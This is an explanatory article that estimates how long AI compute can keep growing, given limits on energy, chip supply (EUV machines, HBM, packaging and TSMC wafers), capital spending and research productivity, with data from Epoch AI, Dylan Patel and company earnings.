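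If chips became no more efficient, AI would use as much power as the Earth absorbs from the sun after 33 years if compute grew tenfold every five years, or after 17 years if it grew 2.5-fold every year. A further 200-fold gain in efficiency would delay this by 12 years in the first case and 6 in the second.

The Earth would become uninhabitable before that if the power came from nuclear plants or from solar collectors in space. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so to radiate twice as much, it must become about 19% hotter in kelvin, which for the Earth's surface is a rise of around 50 °C. Added heat equal to even 1% of absorbed sunlight would warm the surface by roughly 0.7 °C before any climate feedbacks, and AI would reach that level after 23 or 12 years. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most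 of that sunlight anyway, but they cannot supply more power than the sunlight they receive. Growth beyond this point would have to happen off the Earth.

### The limit set by the universe

Even a civilization that spread through space could not increase its computing exponentially forever. Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates one physical limit from the accelerating expansion of the universe. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* warns that engineers may never reach the limits that physics sets.

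Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies eventually pass a horizon beyond which nothing sent from here can reach them. A civilization could send out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into energy and beam it home, but the energy could get back only from machines within half the distance to this horizon. That region contains one-eighth of the volume inside the horizon, and the expansion stretches the returning light, which loses seven-eighths of its energy on average. The civilization could therefore collect only 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, which Krauss and Starkman estimate would be about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

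They then divide by Landauer's kT ln 2. For T they use the lowest temperature a computer could reach without constant cooling, about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, which is set by the faint radiation the horizon gives off. This gives at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed in the entire future, so they conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years.

The 600-year figure starts from a single bit and allows five years for each of 120 tenfold increases. Today's AI chips together could already perform around 10^30 operations a year at their rated speed. From there, tenfold growth every five years would reach the limit in about 450 years, and 2.5-fold growth a year would reach it in about 225.

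## What chip factories can supply

Physics allows for decades of growth, but the machines and cleanrooms in factories limit how many chips the industry can make each year. AI chips depend on a short chain of suppliers, several of which have no serious competitor. AI companies have partly avoided this limit by buying advanced wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs, but that source could run out before 2030.

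### From bare wafer to finished AI chip

Fabs print circuit patterns by lithography, in which a machine uses a mask (a kind of stencil) to project a pattern of light onto a wafer's light-sensitive coating. Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 rounds of lithography, and that around 20 of these print the finest patterns and require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML sells EUV lithography machines.

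An EUV machine makes its light by hitting each droplet of tin three times with a laser. About 18 curved mirrors direct the light while the mask and the wafer move quickly in opposite directions. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometers. ASML can't easily build more of these machines because its suppliers are just as specialized. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, probably with fewer than a thousand people. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it back together, which takes many months.

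TSMC makes around 90% of the world's advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI, which counts the 3 nm to 5 nm nodes as advanced. Patel says a new fab takes two to three years to build. A data center takes less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own fabs. TSMC then places processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with dense wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC calls this step CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Testing comes last, and when a package fails, working memory chips can be lost with it.

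Producing AI chips takes months once the manufacturing capacity exists. In Epoch AI's model, fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Adding fab capacity takes years, so suppliers have to guess in 2026 how many AI chips people will want in 2028 and 2029.

### Where the bottlenecks were in 2024 and 2025

To find out which step was limiting AI chip production, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went to the four largest US designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

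Companies don't publish the supply figures directly, so Epoch AI estimated them. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up to include other manufacturers. That gave 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for chips sold in 2025. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the total market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For packaging, it used outside estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity, which gave about 600,000 wafers. It adjusted each total to cover the months in which 2025's chips used that component.

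To estimate demand, Epoch AI added the unsold stock that Nvidia and AMD report to its own estimates of chip sales. It then calculated how much silicon, memory and packaging those chips had used, allowing for units that fail. Because prices, failure rates and delays are uncertain, it repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

In 2025 the four designers used over 90% of the packaging capacity and over 90% of the HBM by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks.

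The shares alone are weaker evidence for this than they look, because manufacturers produce HBM and CoWoS packaging almost exclusively for AI, and AI companies would use nearly all of the supply even if there were plenty. The shares do show how designers could get more of each input. AI used only about 12% of logic wafers, so designers could get up to about eight times as many by outbidding phone and PC companies. AI already used nearly all the HBM and packaging, so designers had to wait for suppliers to expand.

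Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the first bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. This almost fivefold increase in two years roughly matched the growth in AI chip sales. The shortage eased, and the four designers' share of packaging output fell to 80–85%.

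HBM then became the bottleneck. Newer chips need much more of it; Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. US export controls cut off Chinese buyers, but the four US designers took up their share and used nearly the whole supply in the second half of 2025. Memory rose from about half the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

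### Checking the 12% figure

How long AI chips can outgrow the rest of the industry depends heavily on the 12% figure, which can be checked against chip sales. Epoch AI's sales data imply that companies bought roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At 1 to 1.25 H100-equivalents per die, that is 11 to 14 million dies. About 63 dies of the H100's size fit on a standard wafer, so the chips would have needed around 180,000 to 220,000 wafers, or 5–7% of the supply, if every die had worked, and 8–10% if a third had failed.

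Epoch AI also counts chips that Nvidia and AMD had started making but not yet sold, and other designers may get less computing power from each die than Nvidia does. So 12% looks about right, or slightly high. Both calculations use the same sales estimates, so this check could not reveal an error in them.

A bigger problem is that Epoch AI's figure counts only the AI chips. The networking chips and ordinary processors used alongside them in data centers also need advanced wafers, but they are counted in the other 88%. Patel says that by the end of 2026 most of Nvidia's processors, switches and networking chips will be on the 3 nm node. AI data centers as a whole therefore use more than 12% of advanced logic and have less room to expand their share.

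### Shortages in late 2026

Logic wafers are now scarce too. In June, TSMC's C.C. Wei told reporters that demand had outstripped supply and that "restrictions are everywhere" (Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He said TSMC was also short of chipmaking equipment, which equipment makers blamed on a lack of parts from their suppliers. TSMC's 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity remained tight in September (Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

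TSMC is expanding faster than it ever has. On its October earnings call, Wei said it had nearly 25 construction projects under way. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports plans for 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and another five or six plants abroad. TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027 and announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. The same day, it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%. Orders that arrive in October can hardly change what TSMC builds by December, and it left this year's capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

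Memory supply is even tighter. SK hynix said in October that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. It expects the shortage to last through 2030. Samsung has sold all of its 2027 HBM and expects tight supply to continue into 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Supply is tight partly because the next generations of HBM use larger dies, so each wafer yields fewer of them.

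Companies made these statements to investors, and customers tend to ask for more than they need when they expect to receive only part of their request. "Sold out through 2029" also includes volumes that SK hynix is still negotiating. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports a firmer figure: long-term agreements with 14 major customers cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Those agreements require deposits, which makes it costly for customers to back out.

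SK hynix is building the shells of new fabs early but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines as demand requires, 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. This should let it respond faster if the boom continues and limit its losses if memory prices collapse again. Part of the shortage therefore comes from caution about another collapse.

SK hynix expects DRAM supply to grow by around 25% in 2027. AI computing capacity can keep growing much faster only if AI takes a larger share of DRAM or each processor needs less of it. Both seem to be happening. Some customers are considering HBM stacks of 8 dies instead of 12, so that the same supply can equip more processors.

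### ASML's plans

In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard ("low-NA") EUV machines in 2026. That is over 45% more than it delivered in 2025, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the July earnings call. ASML planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines and then 110. TSMC does not plan to use the newer high-NA machines until 2030.

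By October, ASML's planned supply was no longer enough. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quotes chief executive Christophe Fouquet as saying that it "will not fully meet" demand in either 2027 or 2028. ASML is therefore seeking to increase capacity by more than 30% for 2028, and some customers have asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

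ASML also sells upgrades that make customers' existing machines work faster. In the third quarter, demand for these upgrades was strong enough to push its service and upgrade sales above forecast. Upgrades help during a shortage because they don't require a new machine or much more cleanroom space.

### Patel's EUV ceiling

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. The argument starts with one gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips. To make those chips, fabs need about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. With 20 EUV exposures each, the 3 nm wafers alone require

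55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million exposures

The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it manages

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5 per gigawatt.

Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March 2026. Patel expected ASML to make about 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and around 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to roughly 700. Making a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about 3.5 machines, so if all 700 made only AI chips, the industry could produce 700/3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

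The forecast of machine numbers soon looked too low. Patel thought even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, but four months later ASML was considering about 110 for 2028. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports the same figure from JPMorgan analysts who had met ASML's finance chief. If output reached 110 in 2028 and then stayed flat, there would be about 755 machines by the end of 2030, and the ceiling would rise to about 215 gigawatts. If output instead kept growing 30% a year after 2028, the ceiling would be nearly 250 gigawatts.

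Changes in machine speed could have a larger effect. Patel ignored future improvements "for simplicity's sake", although ASML is working to raise the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. That would less than double the average output per machine, because machines also spend time moving the wafer and many older ones will still be in use. If the average machine became 50% faster, a gigawatt would need only 2.3 machines.

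As Patel acknowledges, the weakest assumption is the share of machines used to make AI chips, because people will still want phones, PCs and cars in 2030.

| Assumption | Machines in 2030 | Machines per gigawatt | Share serving AI | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 700 | 3.5 | 100% | 200 |
| ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028, then stays flat | 755 | 3.5 | 100% | 215 |
| Machines 50% faster | 700 | 2.3 | 100% | 300 |
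| Half the machines serve AI | 700 | 3.5 | 50% | 100 |
| All three changes | 755 | 2.3 | 50% | 160 |

The changes partly cancel out, so 200 gigawatts is a reasonable rough ceiling, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

Patel's and Epoch AI's numbers together imply that, at 20 exposures per wafer, all the advanced logic wafers for 2025's chips would have needed only about 115 machines. Chipmakers had more than twice that many. Memory, newer nodes and development work must account for some of the others, but if machines also process fewer wafers than Patel assumes, the ceiling is lower than 200 gigawatts.

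Other parts of the factory could run short first. Making 200 gigawatts of chips would take about 12 million advanced logic wafers a year, over 3.5 times the 2025 supply. Supply would have to grow about 30% a year to reach that by 2030. If it grew 14% a year, it would support only about 105 gigawatts, even if every wafer went to AI. The DRAM would take another 34 million wafers a year, or 2.8 million a month. Patel points out that no company makes one million wafers a month on a single process. Altman's plan alone would need about as many advanced logic wafers as the world used for 2025's chips.

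Patel blames ASML's slow expansion on scarce skills and on suppliers who have lived through many busts and don't believe the forecasts. Money is unlikely to be the limit. The 3.5 EUV machines needed to make chips for a one-gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion, so buyers could pay far more for the machines if that would get them more.

Dwarkesh Patel suggested that fabs could get around the limit by making AI chips on older machines, using the world's 7 nm capacity, since much of the gain in AI chips since then has come from better designs. Dylan Patel agreed that this might happen if compute became valuable enough, but he expected a heavy loss of performance, because a model would have to be spread over more chips and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. By his figures, Blackwell systems can run some models about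 20 times as fast as Hopper systems, though both generations use essentially the same process node. This mostly supports Dwarkesh Patel's point, because better networking and packaging would also help older chips. Dylan Patel replied that designers could carry over some of those improvements to 7 nm, but not all.

### How long AI can take a larger share of wafers

For advanced wafers, yearly growth in AI compute is the product of three factors:

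growth in AI compute = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share × growth in compute per wafer

Suppose that the supply of advanced wafers grows 14% a year, close to the 13% growth in total wafer area over the latest year, and that compute per wafer grows 1.3-fold. Both are assumptions. If AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, AI's share has to grow each year by a factor of

2.5 / (1.14 × 1.3) ≈ 1.69

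Starting from 12% in 2025, the share would be about 20% in 2026, 34% in 2027, 58% in 2028 and 97% in 2029. By the formula for a growing share, it would reach 100% after

ln(1/0.12) / ln(1.69) ≈ 4 years

More than a year of that has already passed.

| Change to the assumptions | Years from 2025 until the share gain runs out |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| Wafer supply grows 25% a year | 4.9 |
| Compute per wafer grows 12% a year | 3.2 |
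| AI data centers already used 20% in 2025 | 3.1 |
| AI can take at most half of advanced wafers | 2.7 |
| AI compute only doubles each year | 7.1 |

The 25% case may be closer to what chipmakers are planning, because ASML's plans would increase the number of EUV machines by about that much each year. But newer nodes and DRAM need more EUV exposures, so wafer supply may grow more slowly than the number of machines. The 12% case uses the improvement per die between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. On that evidence, 1.3-fold is optimistic, although it could be right for work that benefits from better memory and networking.

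The most realistic correction is probably the one that caps AI's share of advanced chips. Apple and other phone makers will not give up all of theirs, and TSMC has reasons to keep them as customers. Patel says TSMC prefers to supply steadier businesses, such as ordinary server processors, before a market that might crash. If AI can take only half, the gain from its growing share runs out around the beginning of 2028.

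The shift already appears well advanced. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would have more than 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. He put that capacity at roughly 150,000 wafers a month, so Nvidia's share would be about 1.3 million wafers a year. If total advanced supply grew 14% a year from 2025, Nvidia alone would have about 29% of it in 2027, compared with the 34% calculated above for all AI chips. Dylan Patel went further and said that phones and PCs had almost no capacity left to give up. That is hard to reconcile with AI's 12% share in 2025, unless he meant the newest nodes and the memory that AI chips compete for.

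A larger share of logic wafers also helps only if there is enough memory to go with them. AI chips already use nearly all HBM, so supplying more of them requires higher HBM output. That output can grow faster than total DRAM output only if manufacturers keep moving wafers from ordinary DRAM, which would leave less memory for PCs and phones. Wei already expects PC makers to cut back on memory and lower their specifications.

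Once the share of logic wafers stopped rising, the other two factors would increase compute by only about 48% a year on these assumptions, or tenfold in almost six years. For compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry would have to expand advanced wafer supply by more than 90% a year. ASML's planned 30% increases are far below that, and fabs also take two to three years to build.

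## What continued growth costs

Epoch AI expects worldwide capital expenditure on AI (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Computing capacity has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper, and companies have covered the difference by spending more each year. Even if suppliers could build enough fabs and data centers, companies can't keep increasing their spending this way for another decade unless the world economy starts growing much faster.

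### How much compute the leading labs can still take over

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, have increased their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You asks how long this can continue.

The best evidence is for OpenAI, which has disclosed that its rented data centers had an electrical capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Given the Nvidia chips it was probably using, those figures correspond to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI therefore had 10–15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had a million or more H100-equivalents, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own about a third of all AI compute, but perhaps half of that serves cloud customers,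 advertising and other uses outside their frontier labs. The five labs together probably used less than half of the world total.

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the stock and both grow fourfold a year while the stock keeps tripling, their share will grow by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in just under five. If all five labs grew that fast from a combined share of 45%, they would have the entire stock in less than three years.

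Much of the remaining compute is hard to get because cloud companies have promised it to other customers under long contracts. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a competitor. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Once the labs can't increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Josh You calculates that growing fourfold a year would then require capital expenditure to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. This understates the long-run increase. If chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, as in his article, spending would have to triple annually (4/1.3 ≈ 3.1). At that rate, it would exceed $9 trillion in 2029.

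AI progress would continue even if compute grew more slowly. Josh You sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because the stock of chips would keep rising for years even if spending stayed flat. Chips would also keep improving, and labs can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. But the labs would lose the rapid growth in compute that has driven much of their progress.

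### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Suppose spending on AI is 1% of world output and grows 70% a year, while output grows 5%. The share then multiplies by 1.7/1.05, or 1.62, each year. It reaches 10% after

ln(10) / ln(1.62) ≈ 4.8 years

and 100% after twice as long, 9.6 years. Companies would have to stop well before that. The world invests only about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses, roads and machinery, and AI would need all of that investment after 6.7 years.

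U.S. investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking has risen quickly, from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The time left depends heavily on how fast compute is supposed to grow. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the figures are:

| Growth in AI compute | Growth in spending per year | Years from 1% to 10% of world output | Years from 1% to 100% |
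|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold per year | 208% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 2.5-fold per year | 92% | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 2.2-fold per year | 70% | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Tenfold in five years | 22% | 15 | 31 |

The second row may be slightly too pessimistic. AI capacity sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the largest buyers have increased their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. Either compute per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year, or chips have taken a larger share of the spending.

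At the rate claimed for transistors, money would hardly be a constraint before the 2040s. It was even less of a constraint for most of the industry's history. Moore's figures for 1968 to 2002 imply that a dollar bought about 57% more transistors each year. At that rate, output could have grown tenfold every five years with almost no increase in revenue.

### Cash flow in the third quarter of 2026

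Until recently, the large cloud companies could pay for their data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 onward. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

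That appears to be what happened. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four largest companies' capital expenditure in that quarter at over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. The free cash flow figures below come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | When Epoch AI's trend reached zero |
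|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | Q1 2027 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Q3 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | Q3 2028 |

The four together spent about $26 billion more than they took in. That total excludes Oracle, but Epoch AI found that Oracle's capital expenditure had already exceeded its operating cash flow by June.

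One quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and bought inventory for its TPU sales, while Microsoft had more cash left partly because some suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so the total could turn positive again by the end of the year. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the last 12 months was still $62 billion, though this was 70% less than a year earlier.

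A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a server up front but spreads the cost over the server's useful life when it calculates profit. Alphabet, for example, uses six years for servers and networking equipment. All five companies in Epoch AI's analysis were profitable.

Large technology companies now depend more on outside investors. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. Meta is paying only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029. Such arrangements make current capital expenditure a poor guide to what a company will eventually pay. Alphabet alone has future purchase commitments of $924 billion.

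Some investors have become wary. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after it published these results, although slower growth in its search business also contributed (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's shares fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4%.

The companies plan to spend still more next year. Fitzgerald expects the largest four to increase capital expenditure by only about 37%, from $720–740 billion in 2026 to about $1 trillion in 2027. Yicai reports that the industry expects $1.3 trillion, an increase of about 78%. Fitzgerald's figure would mean that the 70% trend is already ending, but such forecasts have been too low before. Wall Street's average forecast of AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). S&P Global, a credit rating agency, expects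 the cash flow of six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to recover only by 2029.

### Borrowing against future AI revenue

AI labs generate far less cash from operations than the large cloud companies, and the data centers they are planning cost far more than their profits. They therefore depend on outside investors, some of whom lend against revenue the labs haven't earned yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of data center investment when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026, Epoch AI could trace nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

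Most of it pays for Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than 1 GW of equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can take the equipment, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most remaining losses on $30 billion of the loan. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75% interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion carries 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, with Google backing the rent.

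Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' compute. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same financing structure for more than 20 GW of equipment through 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would require about $700 billion in loans.

These deals show that lenders will finance tens of billions of dollars of equipment for a young company when a rich supplier takes on much of the risk. They are weaker evidence that lenders would finance spending that triples each year. Broadcom and Google profit from Anthropic's growth, so if Anthropic failed, they would lose a large customer just as they had to pay its debts. A supplier can give only so many guarantees before lenders start to doubt them.

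The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is the main bottleneck. It says the data centers the world may want by 2030 would cost nearly $7 trillion. Its article introduces a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out AI chips but have no large older business to pay for them. Capital could well be the main bottleneck for such companies but not for Google or Microsoft.

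So far, AI revenue has grown quickly enough to encourage lenders. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026), and $16.95 billion in the third quarter alone (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Growth has slowed, with revenue rising about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second and 46% from the second to the third, but the latest rate would still multiply revenue by 4.6 if sustained for a year.

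Compute has also become more expensive for Anthropic. In late 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. That rose to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third, according to Sacra, a research firm. Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

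Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's compute commitments have reached $895 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of an earlier $630 billion total, or $441 billion. The company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it will have to pay most of that $441 billion from future revenue or new funding.

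### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) argued that money for the largest computer systems used to train a model would run short by the end of the decade. GPT-4's system in 2022 had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Nesov expected an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in 2026 and to be about 160 times as fast as GPT-4's system, which is 3.55-fold growth a year. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.4-fold a year, so the cost of the largest system had to rise 2.35-fold a year.

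The Abilene system would cost about $25 billion. At the same rate of increase, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first figure "borderline plausible" and the second impossible unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending then stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper. From 2022 to 2028 it would have increased about 2,000-fold. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take

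ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

so it would arrive around 2050.

In the discussion below the post, Nesov accepted that spending would probably continue to rise by about 10% a year on average, which gives 1.1 × 1.4, or about 1.55-fold growth in compute a year. A commenter reached the same rate by assuming that chip production grows 30% a year and chips improve by 20% a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. Nesov calls this a slowdown, but it amounts to ninefold growth in five years, almost exactly the growth originally claimed for transistors.

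Companies can afford more now than in 2025, when Nesov put the capital expenditure of a large cloud company at about $80 billion a year. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, and Meta, the lowest of the four, expects to spend at least $135 billion. A $140 billion training system in 2028 now looks affordable, but a $770 billion system in 2030 would cost more than all four companies combined are spending this year.

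When a reader asked how much revenue would justify such spending, Nesov answered that it depended on the size of the market. If AI didn't get much better than it was in 2025, the winning companies might each earn around $100 billion a year, like today's technology giants. If AI got much better, they could compete for part of the world's wages, which come to tens of trillions of dollars. A commenter replied that investors don't have to guess the size of the market, because they can see what earlier data centers earned before they pay for new ones. A forecast of investment should therefore start from a forecast of revenue, the commenter argued.

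Anthropic's revenue is now running at $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Together that is roughly $100 billion, or a tenth of the world's AI capital expenditure. Suppose their revenue triples each year while capital expenditure grows 70%. Revenue catches up after

ln(10) / ln(3/1.7) ≈ 4.1 years

by which time each would be about 7% of world output. This is a demanding test, because advertising and ordinary cloud services also pay for some of the chips. Still, it suggests that AI revenue could support a few more years of rapid growth if AI does a substantial share of the world's paid work by around 2030. After that, revenue would soon run into the size of the economy too, unless AI made the economy itself grow much faster.

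### Rock's law

A much older argument about money concerns the factories. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a fab doubles about every four years. TSMC's Fab 18, which opened in 2020, cost about $17 billion. World output that year was about $85 trillion, or 5,000 times as much, which is 12.3 doublings. If the world economy doubles every 25 years, one fab will cost as much as the whole of world output after

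12.3 / (1/4 − 1/25) ≈ 59 years

or around 2080. On the same assumptions, a fab will cost 1% of world output by about 2047.

The rising cost of fabs is a weak argument for a limit on chip output, because a new fab also produces much more than an old one. If a fab costs twice as much and makes four times as many transistors, each transistor costs half as much. The industry can then increase its output while building fewer fabs, as Moore's figures show it did for decades.

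The argument is stronger if fabs become so large that the industry can't afford even one at a time. A fab built for a fiftieth of the money would make much less than a fiftieth of the chips, partly because some of the machines can't be scaled down at all. An EUV machine, for example, produces no usable light if its laser is too weak.

Companies would probably respond by keeping old fabs running longer or choosing cheaper designs, and chip output could keep growing, but more slowly. The slowdown in transistor density growth is a more immediate problem. If the cost of a fab doubles every four years, it grows 19% a year, while on imec's roadmap, logic density grows only about 10% a year. To keep the cost per transistor level, each new generation of logic fabs would have to process about 8% more wafers for every year between generations.

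The fabs that make AI chips still cost little compared with the data centers that use them. Dylan Patel's figures put the EUV machines needed to make a data center's chips at about 2% of the data center's cost. Data centers will therefore strain the world's finances long before fabs do.

### The growing number of researchers

Progress in chips also requires people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law between 1971 and 2014. They added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate the semiconductor share of diversified companies' research. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the "effective number of researchers", which is how many such people the money could have hired.

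"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses research spending to estimate the number of researchers working on chips. That number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at the same rate. Each researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, a decline of 6.8% a year. The total decline ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending is counted. Counting only Intel's spending gives 347-fold, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research.

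The main risk is that Bloom and colleagues missed some early research by companies that later disappeared, which would exaggerate the increase in research. They included forgotten firms such as Fairchild to reduce this error, and any remaining error would have to be enormous to explain the whole 18-fold rise. They also suggest that the rapid expansion of research may have made productivity fall so fast, because more people used up the easier ideas sooner. If so, a smaller increase in research would slow progress less than one would expect from the 18-fold figure.

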